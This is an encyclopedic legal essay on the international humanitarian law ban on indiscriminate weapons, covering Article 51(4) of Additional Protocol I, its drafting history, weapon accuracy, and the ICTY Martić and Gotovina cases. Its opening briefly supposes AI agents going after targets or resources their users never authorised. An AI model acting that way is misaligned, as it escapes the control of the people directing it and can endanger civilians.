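# The ban on weapons whose effects cannot be limited, and whether it covers AI agents

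## What the rule says and where it came from

International humanitarian law (IHL), which military lawyers often call the law of armed conflict, governs the conduct of war. It forbids armed forces to use weapons that they cannot aim at a military target or whose effects they cannot keep within legal limits. The main written source of this rule is Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions for wars between states. The rule took shape in an age of area bombing, poison gas and germ warfare. Governments now interpret how it applies to autonomous weapons, which select and strike targets without further human intervention once activated. It might also cover an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal through many steps of its own choosing, when the agent goes after targets or resources that its users never authorised. Whether it does depends largely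 on the wording and history of a few lines of treaty text.

Biological weapons are the clearest case. Suppose an army releases an infectious agent over an enemy barracks. The barracks is a lawful target and the army may hit it precisely, but infected soldiers can carry the disease home on leave, and the army cannot stop the outbreak. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes IHL and publishes influential readings of it. Its *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks* takes the example of biological weapons from a United States Air Force pamphlet, which explains that their effects escape the launcher's control after launch, may hit soldiers and civilians alike, and always carry a risk of excessive civilian deaths.

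### The wording of Article 51(4)

The article first prohibits indiscriminate attacks and then defines them. Crimes of War's *Protection of the civilian population* reprints the definition, which has three limbs:

- (a) attacks that the attacker does not direct at a specific military objective;
- (b) attacks with a method or means of combat that nobody can direct at a specific military objective;
- (c) attacks with a method or means of combat whose effects "cannot be limited as required by this Protocol".

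A closing condition then applies to all three. The attacks must "consequently" be of a nature to strike military and civilian targets "without distinction".

Those last two words refer to the principle of distinction, on which the whole article rests. Under Article 48 of the Protocol, the parties to a conflict must distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and must direct their operations only against military objectives. The ICRC (2014) considers the ban on indiscriminate attacks to follow from this principle.

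Article 52(2) sets a two-part test for military objectives, which the ICRC explains in its online casebook. The object must contribute effectively to the enemy's military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Its destruction, capture or neutralisation must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The drafters defined military objectives and treated everything else as civilian, because almost any object can become a military objective once an army uses it. The conference committee that drafted these articles chose "definite" over at least seven other adjectives, including "direct", "clear", "immediate" and "substantial", according to CDDH's *Reports of Committee III* (1974; CDDH is the conference's French acronym).

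"Attack" is a technical term too. Under Article 49, an attack is any act of violence "against the adversary", and defensive acts count as well as offensive ones, so a garrison that shells an invader is attacking. If harm involves no violence, or is not against the adversary, the first question is whether it counts as an attack at all, and only then whether Article 51(4) prohibits it. An ICRC draft of 1956 was narrower and required violence "by force of arms". The final definition omits that phrase, so it can more easily cover weapons that do not look like arms. In 1974 some delegations wanted to delete "against the adversary", at a time when states disagreed about how far the Protocol should apply to a state's treatment of its own population. The committee kept the words by 38 votes to 18, with 10 abstentions.

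In the phrase "method or means", "means" are weapons and weapon systems, and "methods" are the ways forces use them.

Limb (a) depends on what the attacker did, whatever the weapon, while limbs (b) and (c) depend on the weapon or tactic. Stephen Townley, a former legal adviser at the United States mission to the United Nations, gives examples of each in *Indiscriminate Attacks and the Past, Present, and Future* (2017): an artillery shell fired blind for limb (a), bombs carried by balloon for limb (b), and biological weapons and poisoned food for limb (c).

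Limb (b) can be called the aiming test, which a weapon passes if its user can direct it at a specific military objective. Limb (c) is then the effects test, which a weapon passes if its user can limit its effects as the Protocol requires. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if it fails either test because of what it is, rather than because of one careless use. A weapon can pass one test and fail the other. A guided missile with a plague warhead passes the aiming test but fails the effects test. A balloon carrying a small charge fails the aiming test even if its blast reaches only a few metres.

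### What "as required by this Protocol" requires

The aiming test is fairly self-contained, but the effects test refers to limits that it does not state. The ICRC admits in its commentary that the argument that the law should ban weapons whose effects exceed the legal limits "begs the question as to what those limitations are".

The obvious candidate is the proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b), which prohibits an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian death, injury or damage that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Other articles set limits for particular kinds of harm. Article 35 prohibits methods and means of warfare that would cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment, and Article 56 protects dams, dykes and nuclear power stations whose destruction could expose civilians to floods or radiation.

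None of this gives a commander a fixed distance or number, although limits of that kind were once considered. Townley recounts that the ICRC's 1956 text would have barred attacks in towns from causing losses beyond the immediate surroundings of the target, and that some participants in that discussion had proposed a limit of 300 metres. Sweden tried and failed to put similar language into the Protocol, and the conference chose the balancing test instead. If proportionality supplies the limit in limb (c), the same spread of harm may be lawful or unlawful depending on the size of the military gain, and a weapon is itself banned only if no realistic gain could justify the harm it does.

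Townley also points out that the Protocol treats a disproportionate attack as one kind of indiscriminate attack, even though an attack on a real military objective that does too much damage nearby does not obviously fit any of the three limbs. The ICRC keeps the two rules separate in its study of customary law. Its reading of limb (c) also relies less on balancing. According to its account of state practice, states have in mind a weapon whose effects nobody can control "in time and space" and which will probably hit military and civilian targets alike. This test is more factual than the treaty's wording suggests, and it resembles an older formula that the treaty dropped.

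Article 57 adds duties of precaution. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose means and methods with the aim of avoiding or at least minimising civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Most delegations preferred "feasible" to "reasonable", and CDDH explains it as meaning practicable or practically possible. The ICRC stresses that the legality of an attack depends on the attacker's evaluation beforehand and not on how many people died, so the outcome alone neither proves nor excuses a violation. This approach assumes that the attacker can make some estimate of what the weapon will do, which is difficult when the weapon's effects are open-ended.

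The word "consequently" in the closing condition can be read as stating a conclusion, that any attack that fits one of the limbs will strike without distinction. It can also be read as adding a further requirement. On that second reading, an attack with an unaimable rocket that lands in an empty desert falls outside the definition, because it hits no civilians. The choice matters a good deal for any claim that a weapon is unlawful in all circumstances, and the delegates who wrote the text did not agree on it.

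### From St Petersburg to the 1956 draft

The idea behind the rule is more than a century older than the Protocol. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, a group of states renounced explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. They reasoned in the preamble that the only legitimate object of war is to weaken the enemy's military forces, and that disabling the greatest possible number of men is enough to achieve this. Meyrowitz (2021), in *The Principle of Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering*, traces this notion of a legitimate object from the Declaration to Additional Protocol I, which expanded on it. The states were concerned with the suffering of soldiers, but if weakening the enemy's forces is the only legitimate object, killing civilians does not serve it, and a weapon that cannot spare them is hard to defend.

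Early treaties dealt with one weapon at a time. A Hague declaration of 1899, for instance, prohibited launching projectiles and explosives from balloons. A general rule about uncontrollable weapons came only after the Second World War. In 1954 the Red Cross movement's Board of Governors asked the ICRC for a text that would protect civilians from "atomic, chemical and bacteriological warfare". The ICRC responded with its *Draft Rules for the Limitation of the Dangers* (1956), which had a chapter headed "Weapons with uncontrollable effects".

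Article 14 of that draft prohibited weapons if their harmful effects could endanger civilians by spreading "to an unforeseen degree" or by getting beyond their users' control, whether in how far they reached or how long they lasted. It mentioned incendiary, chemical, bacteriological and radioactive agents in particular, and it also banned delayed-action weapons liable to harm civilians later. Article 15 required any weapon capable of serious damage to the civilian population to carry, so far as possible, a safety device that would make it harmless once it escaped its users' control.

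The ICRC presented the draft to a Red Cross conference in New Delhi in 1957, and the conference encouraged it to send the text on to governments. An introductory note to the ICRC's *Draft Rules for the Limitation of the Dangers* (1956) records that virtually no reaction followed. The draft's broad scope probably did not help, since a ban on any weapon whose radioactive effects could escape control would have been hard to reconcile with the nuclear arsenals that several states were then building.

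The idea survived among jurists. In 1969 the Institute of International Law, a learned society, declared in Edinburgh that existing law already prohibited such weapons. Its resolution, *The Distinction Between Military Objectives and Non-Military Objects in General* (1969), covers weapons whose destructive effect is too great to be confined to specific military objectives "or is otherwise uncontrollable (self-generating weapons)", as well as "blind" weapons. The wording on uncontrollable effects contains the later effects test, and the reference to "blind" weapons contains the later aiming test. In the same year a report by the ICRC (1969) put the prohibition of "non-directed" weapons first among the areas where the law needed development.

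### The conference of 1974–77

Before the Diplomatic Conference opened in Geneva, government experts disagreed over whether the rule should depend on the weapon or on the attacker's intent. According to Townley, the ICRC proposed in 1972 to ban attacks that were indiscriminate "by their nature". The United States, Belgium, Canada, West Germany and the United Kingdom responded by proposing to cover only attacks "intentionally launched indiscriminately". The ICRC's next draft, prepared for the conference, removed any reference to the attacker and covered means and methods that "strike or affect indiscriminately" civilians and combatants. The final article is a compromise. It prohibits attacks, which someone must carry out, but two of its three limbs describe those attacks by the properties of the weapon or tactic.

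A working group needed several rounds to draft the text, and CDDH called its opening passage "surprisingly troublesome". By March 1975 the committee had general agreement on the three parts of the definition and adopted the text by consensus, but it had no such agreement on what those parts implied. "Many but not all" of the delegates who commented thought the definition did not make any means or method unlawful in all circumstances. They thought it covered weapons that are legitimate in some situations and break the Protocol's limits in others.

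France forced a roll-call vote on the article when it reached the plenary in May 1977. The official record, CDDH, lists 77 votes in favour, one against and 16 abstentions. The French delegate, Paolini, accepted the principle but objected that paragraphs 4, 5 and 7 were so complex that they would seriously hamper a country's defence against invasion. He asked, for example, where a "specific military objective" ends in the industrial zone of a large city, or in a forest that shelters both enemy troops and refugees. Italy abstained, chiefly over paragraph 4 and the paragraph on human shields, and complained that parts (b) and (c) of paragraph 4 were vague. West Germany and Turkey also abstained. Turkey had first asked for a separate vote on each paragraph, but the conference refused by 36 votes to 19, with 34 abstentions, so we don't know how paragraph 4 would have fared on its own.

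The states that voted yes also understood the ban differently. The British delegate said paragraph 4 did not in itself prohibit any specific weapon, and Canada agreed. East Germany welcomed the ban because it put humanitarian principles above the "uncontrolled development" of sophisticated weapons that disregarded human rights from the outset. France stated in the ICRC's *Statement at the Diplomatic Conference* that it could not let the Protocol prohibit any specific weapon it considered necessary for its defence.

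### What the change of wording cost

Between 1956 and 1977, the wording changed from "escape from control" to "cannot be limited as required". The two tests differ, though they would cover many of the same weapons, especially germs.

The test in the 1956 draft was whether a weapon's users still control its effects, while the Protocol's test is whether those effects stay within a set of legal limits. Suppose a weapon escapes its operator's control for an hour in a thinly populated area. It fails the 1956 test if the loss of control endangers the civilians who live there, but it may pass the Protocol's test because the likely harm may still be small relative to the military gain. Conversely, a bomb that does exactly what its crew intends can fail the Protocol's test if its blast is too large for the place where they drop it.

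A smaller change may matter more in practice. Article 14 prohibited weapons whose effects *could* spread or escape, while limb (c) applies where the effects *cannot* be limited. Anyone who relies on limb (c) has to show that limiting the effects is impossible, and a state defending its weapon can answer that careful use, a better setting or a more remote target would keep them within bounds. The Protocol also dropped the word "unforeseen". Unpredictability was a ground of illegality in the 1956 text, but under the Protocol it matters only through its effect on proportionality and precautions. Article 51 also has nothing like the safety device in Article 15, the only provision in this line of texts that dealt with a weapon itself escaping its users' control.

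The new wording had some merit, because almost every weapon can go astray and a ban on everything that might escape control would have covered a large part of any arsenal. By tying the test to the other limits in the Protocol, the drafters produced a text that 77 states could vote for. But they also left it unclear whether the rule bans a weapon that is out of control but not, so far as anyone can tell, excessively harmful.

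### Which states the rule binds

France cast the only vote against Article 51 but joined the Protocol in 2001, as its 158th party. ICRC documents show that it made no reservation to paragraph 4, though it declared that the Protocol concerns only conventional weapons and does not regulate nuclear ones. The Guide to Humanitarian Law counts nine states with nuclear weapons, four of which have not ratified the Protocol and so are not bound by it as a treaty. Those four, the United States, India, Pakistan and Israel, all voted for the article in 1977.

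States that have not joined the Protocol can still be bound by customary law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law, even without a treaty. Pocar explains that provisions of the Protocol that reproduce custom have general force, while provisions that add something new bind only the states that ratified or acceded to it. Article 51(4) therefore binds other states only if it reproduces custom.

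The ICRC considers the whole definition customary law, in civil wars as well as wars between states. In its study of customary law, Rule 11 prohibits indiscriminate attacks, Rule 12 repeats the three limbs and the closing condition, and Rule 71 prohibits weapons that are "by nature indiscriminate". The only substantive change is in limb (c), which replaces "this Protocol" with "international humanitarian law" so that the rule can apply to states outside the treaty. The ICRC cites military manuals and official statements, including those of the United States and India, and reports that it found no official contrary practice. The International Court of Justice added support in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, where it remarked that the ban on weapons incapable of distinguishing between civilian and military targets is "intransgressible".

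Not everyone accepts that the Protocols as a whole are customary law. Yves Sandoz, long the ICRC's director of international law, defended them against the American critics John Murphy and Hays Parks, but conceded in *Commentary* that nobody can simply affirm or deny that they are customary law. Not all the delegates in 1977 thought they were codifying custom. According to CDDH, the United Kingdom described the first three paragraphs of Article 51 as a reaffirmation of customary rules but did not say so of the fourth. Sweden, a supporter, said that paragraphs 4 and 5 introduced "new elements". Custom can grow after a treaty, so these statements do not settle whether the rules are customary today, but they do mean that the case for customary status has to rest mainly on practice since 1977.

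That practice is uneven across the three limbs, and the effects test, limb (c), has the weakest support. The ICRC's commentary derives limbs (a) and (b) from the ban on attacking civilians, but bases limb (c) on a "logical argument". Two later treaty texts on mines and booby-traps, Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and its amended version, contain the definition without limb (c). The omission may only reflect that a mine's blast does not spread. But scholars who read the definition into Additional Protocol II, the treaty on civil wars, also included only (a) and (b). And the ICRC relies on limb (b) to explain Rule 71, the ban on weapons as such. Support for limb (c) comes from the manuals that include it and from a 1981 Red Cross conference resolution that urged parties to conflicts not to use weapons whose effects they cannot limit.

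The United States accepts that some weapons are inherently indiscriminate, but its test is demanding. Under its Law of War Manual, which Townley quotes, any use of the weapon must necessarily violate distinction and proportionality, so that its use is "expected to be illegal in all circumstances". The manual notes that few weapons have met that description. A state that reviews a new weapon before adopting it, as Article 36 of the Protocol requires of its parties, can therefore reach a different answer depending on whether it starts from the treaty text, the ICRC's reading of custom or the American manual. The differences are slight for a weapon that nobody can aim, but much larger for one that hits its first target accurately and then has effects that its user did not choose.

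## Weapons that cannot be aimed at a military target

No weapon always lands exactly where its user aims it, so the aiming test has to allow for some error, but the Protocol does not specify how much. Judges have considered this question mainly in cases about unguided rockets and artillery, where they heard detailed evidence about how far shots stray.

### Measuring accuracy

Engineers usually describe the accuracy of a missile or shell by its circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the aim point within which half of the shots fall. Suppose that misses are equally likely in every direction and follow a bell curve, so that small errors are common and large ones rare. The chance *p* that one shot lands within a distance *r* of the aim point is then:

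p = 1 − 2^(−(r/CEP)²)

When *r* equals the CEP, the exponent is −1 and *p* is one half, as the definition requires. Because the formula squares the ratio, the chance of a hit drops steeply once the CEP exceeds the size of the target. For a large headquarters with a radius of 200 metres, the results are:

| CEP | Chance that one shot lands on the target | Shots needed for an even chance of at least one hit |
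|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 0.1% | 625 |
| 1 km | 2.7% | 25 |
| 200 m | 50% | 1 |
| 50 m | over 99.99% | 1 |

Actual fire is less regular than the circular error probable (CEP) suggests. Artillery shells scatter more along the line of fire than across it, and a wrong map reference or a misjudged wind shifts the whole pattern away from the target. The CEP also leaves out a shell's effects after it lands. An artillery witness told the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) that unguided ammunition has some built-in inaccuracy, and that each projectile throws out fragments that can fly several hundred metres. A shell can therefore land inside a 200-metre target and still kill people outside it.

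The Protocol sets no minimum chance of a hit, and none of the percentages in the table is a legal limit. A fixed minimum would make little sense, because the formula leaves out what surrounds the target. If an army fires rockets with a CEP of 1 km at a headquarters, about 97% of them miss. The misses harm no civilians if the headquarters is in an empty desert, but in a city they land in the surrounding streets. Similarly, the British military manual allows weapons with a wider area of effect against tanks scattered over an unpopulated desert than against a single communications site in a crowded city. Laurent Gisel, an ICRC lawyer giving his own views, quotes this comparison in the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *Conduct of Hostilities* (2015).

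An attacker could also improve the figures by enlarging *r*. A weapon that cannot hit one ministry may well hit a government district if the attacker treats the whole district as the target. Article 51(5)(a) rules this out in towns by prohibiting area bombardment, which means treating several "clearly separated and distinct" military objectives as if they were one. Some states at the 1974–77 conference understood those words to mean objectives far enough apart for an attacker to strike them separately. Gisel points out that, on that reading, the rule becomes stricter as weapons improve. Two buildings that a bomber crew in 1944 could only have hit together may be separate targets for a guided missile.

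### V-weapons, balloon bombs, Scuds and unguided rockets

Lawyers tend to cite the same few examples of weapons that cannot be aimed at a military target. In most of these examples, the attacker had also chosen an unlawful target, so it isn't obvious how much of the illegality came from the weapon.

Gisel regards Germany's attacks with the V-1, a pilotless flying bomb, and the V-2, a ballistic missile, as the classic example of an indiscriminate attack. Germany fired thousands of them at London and Antwerp in 1944 and 1945, with errors of several kilometres. No crew could have aimed a V-2 at a barracks in London. If half the missiles landed within 5 km of the aim point (a CEP of 5 km), about one in 900 would have landed on a target with a radius of 200 metres. Besides using an inaccurate weapon, Germany was at fault for firing at the city as a whole, and a more accurate missile would only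 have made that attack more effective. It is harder to say whether the V-2 would have been unlawful everywhere, because the same error might have been tolerable against an army camped across several kilometres of empty country. Many delegates had cases of this kind in mind in 1975, when they denied that the definition outlaws any weapon in all circumstances.

Japan's balloon bombs are a clearer case. In 1944 and 1945 Japan released thousands of balloons carrying incendiary and explosive charges, and high-altitude winds took them across the Pacific to North America. The crews chose when and where to launch, but after that they had no influence over where the bombs landed. A CEP would be meaningless because there was no aim point to measure from. The fault lay in the weapon, since even a commander who wanted to attack only shipyards could not have done so with these balloons.

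The Scud missiles that Iraq fired at Israel and Saudi Arabia in the 1991 Gulf War fall between these two. Several military manuals cite them as examples of indiscriminate weapons. Unlike a balloon, though, a Scud has a guidance system, and its crew gives it an aim point. If its CEP is 1 km, half of the missiles fired at the centre of an airbase 2 km across will land on the base, but fewer than 3% of those fired at a ministry will hit it. An early Scud could therefore pass the aiming test against a large, isolated base and fail it against almost anything inside a city. Iraq's attacks were indiscriminate because it fired the missiles at Tel Aviv and Riyadh.

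Armed groups and armies have fired unguided rockets at towns in many wars since. In 2009, a United Nations mission reported on the fighting in Gaza, including the rockets and mortars that armed groups there had fired into Israel. According to Gisel, the mission found no justification in international law for firing weapons that cannot be aimed at specific military targets into areas where civilians live. The mission thus considered both whether the weapon could be aimed and where it landed, much as the Yugoslavia tribunal had done two years earlier.

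### The Orkan rockets at Zagreb

Milan Martić was president of the Republic of Serbian Krajina, a breakaway Serb territory inside Croatia. On 1 May 1995 Croatian forces launched Operation Flash to retake part of it. The same day Martić's chief of staff, General Milan Čeleketić, moved a unit of M-87 Orkan rocket launchers to positions about 50 km south of Zagreb, the Croatian capital. The trial judgment, ICTY (2007), describes the attacks that followed. In mid-morning on 2 May, without warning, rockets hit the city centre, a school, the airport and a village near it. They killed five people, one of them on a tram, and injured at least 160. At midday on 3 May more rockets hit two squares, the national theatre and a children's hospital. Bomblets fell through the theatre's glass roof and injured 18 people. In all, the attack that day injured 54 people and killed two, including a bomb disposal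 technician who was trying to defuse a bomblet outside the hospital.

The Orkan is an unguided rocket whose main military use is against soldiers and armoured vehicles. Those that struck Zagreb carried cluster warheads. Each warhead releases 288 bomblets 800 to 1,000 metres above the target, and these cover roughly two hectares. Each bomblet contains 420 steel pellets that can kill at ten metres, so one rocket scatters about 121,000 pellets. The rocket's inaccuracy is a bigger problem and grows with distance. At its maximum range of 50 km it can stray about 1,000 metres in any direction, and the crews fired from 47 to 51 km away.

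The defence argued that Zagreb contained military targets, including the defence ministry, the presidential palace and the airport. The ministry complex measured about 300 by 400 metres, nearly the same area as the 200-metre circle in the table. The judges did not say what share of rockets falls inside the 1,000-metre zone, so it cannot be converted directly into a CEP. If half of them do, the chance of one rocket bursting over the complex is just under 3%, and if 95% do, it is about 11%. The bomblets would fit inside the twelve-hectare complex, so the problem was more the rocket's aim than the bomblets' spread.

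The results were in line with these odds. Of the three targets that Krajina's general staff reported firing at, the rockets hit only the airport, where one bomblet landed in a car park. The staff also passed on a report that rockets had hit the defence ministry in Križanićeva Street. The ministry is in a different street nearby, but the rockets of 2 May had hit a school in Križanićeva Street.

The trial judges concluded that nobody could have hit a chosen target with the Orkan, given the rocket's characteristics and "the firing range in this specific instance". They also called it an indiscriminate weapon whose use in densely populated areas will cause severe casualties, and therefore held that the presence of military targets in Zagreb was irrelevant. The reference to firing range limits the first finding to shots from nearly 50 km, but "an indiscriminate weapon" seems to describe the Orkan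 at any range.

The appeal judges adopted the narrower version. In ICTY (2008), they said the trial court had found that the Orkan "was used as" an indiscriminate weapon, and they upheld that finding "in the circumstances of the case". They relied on evidence from the expert Jožef Poje, who had testified that the Orkan's high dispersion made it unsuitable for populated areas. He did not dispute that it had proper uses on a battlefield.

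Martić argued that the rocket was precise even at full range, and cited a United Nations memorandum that gave its typical error as an ellipse of 180 by 165 metres. The appeal judges replied that nobody had explained where those figures came from, and that the error depends on the distance. They added that even this smaller error would hardly make the trial court's finding unreasonable. If an error of that size were a CEP, about 60% of rockets would land within 200 metres of the aim point, so the remark suggests that a weapon can fail the aiming test in a city even if it hits a large target more than half the time. But an appeal court reviewing findings of fact decides only whether a reasonable trial court could have made them, so the judges did not rule that such an error is unlawful. Gisel concludes only that nobody should treat one kilometre as the line below which a weapon becomes lawful.

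The defence also pointed out that Krajina had a more powerful rocket, the Luna, and had not used it. The prosecution answered that the Luna would have been the more logical choice for hitting specific military targets. The ICTY appeal judges thought the comparison irrelevant to whether the Orkan was indiscriminate. An attacker who fires an unaimable weapon into a city therefore cannot defend the attack by showing that a worse weapon was available, or that many armies own similar rockets.

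The case has a weakness as a precedent about weapons, because there was strong evidence that Martić and his general, Čeleketić, meant to hit civilians. Čeleketić had told a newspaper in March 1995 that the enemy's weak points were city squares, and that "we know who goes there – civilians". Martić said on the radio that he had ordered the attack in retaliation. The judges nevertheless based the charge of attacking civilians on the weapon, reasoning that anyone who knowingly fires an indiscriminate weapon into a city directs the attack at its inhabitants. This reasoning required them to find that Martić knew what the rocket would do. Poje had conceded that not everyone is familiar with the Orkan's effects, but after the news coverage of 2 May, nobody involved could claim the next day to be unaware of them.

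*Unacceptable Risk* (2015), by the peace organisation PAX, puts part of its discussion of the case under the heading "An indiscriminate weapon with predictable effects". The heading is apt because nobody could have predicted which street a given Orkan would hit, but the firing tables showed in advance how widely the rockets would scatter, and that was enough for the judges.

### Gotovina and the 200-metre standard

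Three months after the attack on Zagreb, Croatia retook most of the Krajina in Operation Storm. General Ante Gotovina commanded its forces in the south, and his artillery shelled the towns of Knin, Benkovac, Obrovac and Gračac. In 2011 the tribunal found that the shelling was indiscriminate and was meant to drive out Serb civilians. It sentenced Gotovina to 24 years in prison and another general, Mladen Markač, to 18, according to SENSE's *Shelling Was Indiscriminate*.

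The towns contained real military targets, and the guns were reasonably accurate. The trial judges had to work out from the craters whether the gunners had aimed at those targets. They applied the same rule of thumb in all four towns. If a shell landed within 200 metres of a target they considered legitimate, they presumed the gunners had fired at it. They treated shells that landed farther away as evidence of an indiscriminate attack.

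Three witnesses had given them figures for accuracy, and the appeal judgment, ICTY (2012), goes through each of them:

- Harry Konings, a Dutch artillery officer, discussed a 155 mm gun firing from 14.5 km. The gun and ammunition alone could shift the impact by up to 55 metres in range and five metres sideways. Wind, air temperature and other outside factors could each add between 18 and 60 metres.
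- Marko Rajčić, who had been Gotovina's own chief of artillery, put the error of a 130 mm gun at 26 km at about 70 to 75 metres in distance and 15 metres along the axis.
- Andrew Leslie, a Canadian officer who had served with the United Nations in Knin, would have accepted a first shot within 400 metres of the target.

None of them had suggested 200 metres. The distances from the guns to the four towns they shelled also varied by as much as eight kilometres, and some of the weapons were BM-21 rocket launchers, which scatter their fire more widely than guns do, so a single margin could not be right for all of them. The ICTY appeal judges unanimously found that the trial court had erred in deriving the standard, according to the summary the presiding judge read out.

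Three of the five judges voted to reverse the convictions. They held that, without a reliable margin of error, they could not rule out that every shell had been aimed at a legitimate target, including army vehicles moving through Knin. Carmel Agius and Fausto Pocar dissented. According to SENSE, Agius stressed that at least 50 projectiles had fallen 300 to 700 metres from the nearest military target. He also stressed that Rajčić himself had put the margin of error below 200 metres.

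The defence had used the same data to argue the opposite. According to the defence figures reported in tportal's *Gotovina defence*, 95% of at least 1,205 projectiles fell within the 200-metre margin, and only 13 fell more than 400 metres from a target. As a rough check, the hit formula gives a CEP of about 96 metres if 95% of shots land within 200 metres. Out of 1,205 shots, one or two should then land beyond 300 metres and none beyond 400. Fifty or more is far too many for one bell curve. The excess could come from the less accurate BM-21s, moving targets, mistakes in aiming or gunners who simply fired at the town. The prosecution and the defence disagreed about exactly these explanations, and the dispute cannot be settled from the distances alone.

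The inaccuracy of Martić's rockets counted against him, because it showed that nobody could aim them at a ministry. In Gotovina's case, a larger margin of error helped the defence, because more of the distant craters could be explained as shots that had missed military targets. If a court considers only limb (a), which depends on what the attacker aimed at, a general with inaccurate guns gets more benefit of the doubt than one with accurate guns. Limb (b) ought to correct for this, because a commander whose guns are too inaccurate should not fire them into a town. But the trial judges had held that the use of the BM-21 in Knin "was not inherently indiscriminate", and in a footnote the ICTY appeal judges declined to say whether weapons with particular margins of error would be lawful in particular settings.

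Gisel calls the failure to offer another standard a missed opportunity. His more basic objection to measuring craters is that the law judges commanders by what they could foresee when they gave the order. A shell may land 500 metres off because of a freak gust of wind, and a reckless barrage may happen to hit its target. The firing tables in the Martić case come closer to what the law requires, because a commander can consult them beforehand. A numerical test could probably work if it relied on a weapon's expected scatter at a given distance and the number of civilians living within that scatter, though someone would still have to decide how many stray shells are too many.

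### Explosive weapons in towns

Since 2011, the ICRC has urged armed forces to avoid using explosive weapons with a wide impact area in densely populated places, because of the significant likelihood of indiscriminate effects. According to Gisel, these weapons are large bombs and missiles, inaccurate weapons such as mortars and unguided artillery, and systems that deliver many munitions at once, such as rocket launchers and cluster bombs. A 1,000-kilogram guided bomb may easily be accurate enough to aim at a military target and still be on the list because its blast reaches far beyond the target.

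In *Principles and rules of international humanitarian law*, the ICRC acknowledges that the law does not ban these weapons in towns, but argues that many artillery, mortar and rocket systems are so inaccurate that it is difficult to direct them at a specific objective, as the law requires. It also emphasises that the prohibition of indiscriminate attacks is absolute. An army with few options has to take fewer precautions, because that duty covers only what is feasible, but the requirement to aim at a specific objective does not depend on what is feasible. An army that has only inaccurate rockets therefore cannot justify firing them into a city by saying it had nothing better. The ICRC also wants commanders assessing proportionality to count foreseeable indirect harm, such as the illness that follows when shelling cuts off a town's water.

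The United States rejected much of this in March 2020, during Irish-led negotiations on a political declaration. In its comments, titled *Draft Political Declaration on Strengthening the Protection of Civilians in Urban Warfare*, it called explosive weapons "legitimate means of warfare" and refused to join any effort to stigmatise them. It deleted a sentence about the "inherent difficulty" of directing wide-area weapons at military objectives in populated areas. It mainly argued that a wide-area weapon can be the least harmful choice, because an army using smaller weapons may have to fire more of them over a longer period. It wanted the declaration to address urban warfare in general and leave the choice of weapon to the existing rules on attacks.

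The American argument is reasonable for a large bomb that lands where its crew aims it, because the remaining question is how much harm it does compared with the alternatives. The argument is much less persuasive for an inaccurate rocket. If nobody can direct the rocket at the target, the attack is already unlawful, however much harm other weapons might have caused. The United States accepts the concept of indiscriminate attacks. Just Security's *The Prohibition on Indiscriminate Attacks* records that in 2022 the US Secretary of State cited "numerous credible reports" of such attacks by Russian forces in Ukraine. Later that year, about 80 states, including the United States, endorsed a legally non-binding final declaration in Dublin.

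Investigators have continued to judge these weapons one attack at a time. The BM-21 launcher that Gotovina's forces used in Knin is better known as the Grad. A fact-finding mission on the 2008 war in Georgia concluded that Georgian forces had made indiscriminate attacks when they used the Grad as an area weapon against the town of Tskhinvali. It based this conclusion on both the weapon's characteristics and its use in a populated area. Other bodies have avoided the aiming test. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights held Colombia responsible for failing to take precautions in its use of cluster munitions at Santo Domingo, and noted that manuals in force at the time already ruled out such weapons in or near villages.

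## Weapons whose effects spread or last beyond the user's control

A weapon that lands exactly where its crew aims it can still be unlawful, because the effects test in Article 51(4)(c) concerns whether anything limits the harm the weapon causes after it lands. In its 1963 ruling on the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the Tokyo District Court remarked that an atomic bomb is so destructive that it has the same result as blind bombing, even if its only target is military.

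Aurel Sari's *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule* (2025) quotes that judgment and distinguishes the limbs by the attacker's intentions. Someone who fires blind, or fires a weapon that nobody can aim, cannot seriously intend to hit only military targets. An attacker who fails the effects test in limb (c) may well intend to hit only those targets, but accepts too much harm to everybody else. Expected harm therefore matters under limb (c) in a way that it does not under limb (b). In Sari's example, firing a grossly inaccurate missile at a target in a capital city breaches limb (b) even if the missile malfunctions or happens to hit only the target.

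Limb (c) covers any kind of effect, whatever produces it. Sari cites the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol for the view that fire and flooding fall under limb (c), and so do the blast and fragments of ordinary explosives. An incendiary bomb may pass the test when dropped on an isolated military base and fail it when dropped on a town, although its user has no more control over the flames on the base.

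### Which limits the effects must respect

The strictest reading of "as required by this Protocol" applies the principle of distinction to a weapon's effects as well as its aim, so the effects must stay inside military objectives. Hardly any weapon could meet that standard. According to a 1976 United States Air Force pamphlet quoted in *Proportionality and precautions in attack* (2017), the law does not require effects to be "strictly confined" to the military objective, but it does restrict weapons whose foreseeable effects cause disproportionate civilian harm.

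In 1923 a commission of jurists at The Hague drafted rules for air warfare that required aircraft to abstain from bombing a target if they could not hit it without the "indiscriminate bombardment" of civilians. The draft did not explain whether harm to any civilian made a raid indiscriminate. In 1938 a British defence committee called so strict an interpretation "clearly impracticable". The question had been open for half a century when, in Sari's view, limb (c) settled it. Under that limb, incidental harm makes an attack unlawful only when the harm exceeds some other limit in the Protocol.

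Sari takes the list of those other limits from a leading commentary on the Protocol by Michael Bothe, Karl Josef Partsch and Waldemar Solf. The limits are proportionality and the rules on the environment and on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations. Only proportionality allows more harm when the target is more important. An attacker who expects widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment cannot justify it by the importance of the target. Article 56 likewise protects a dam even when it is a military objective, if breaching it may release the water and cause severe civilian losses, with a narrow exception for a dam that gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations.

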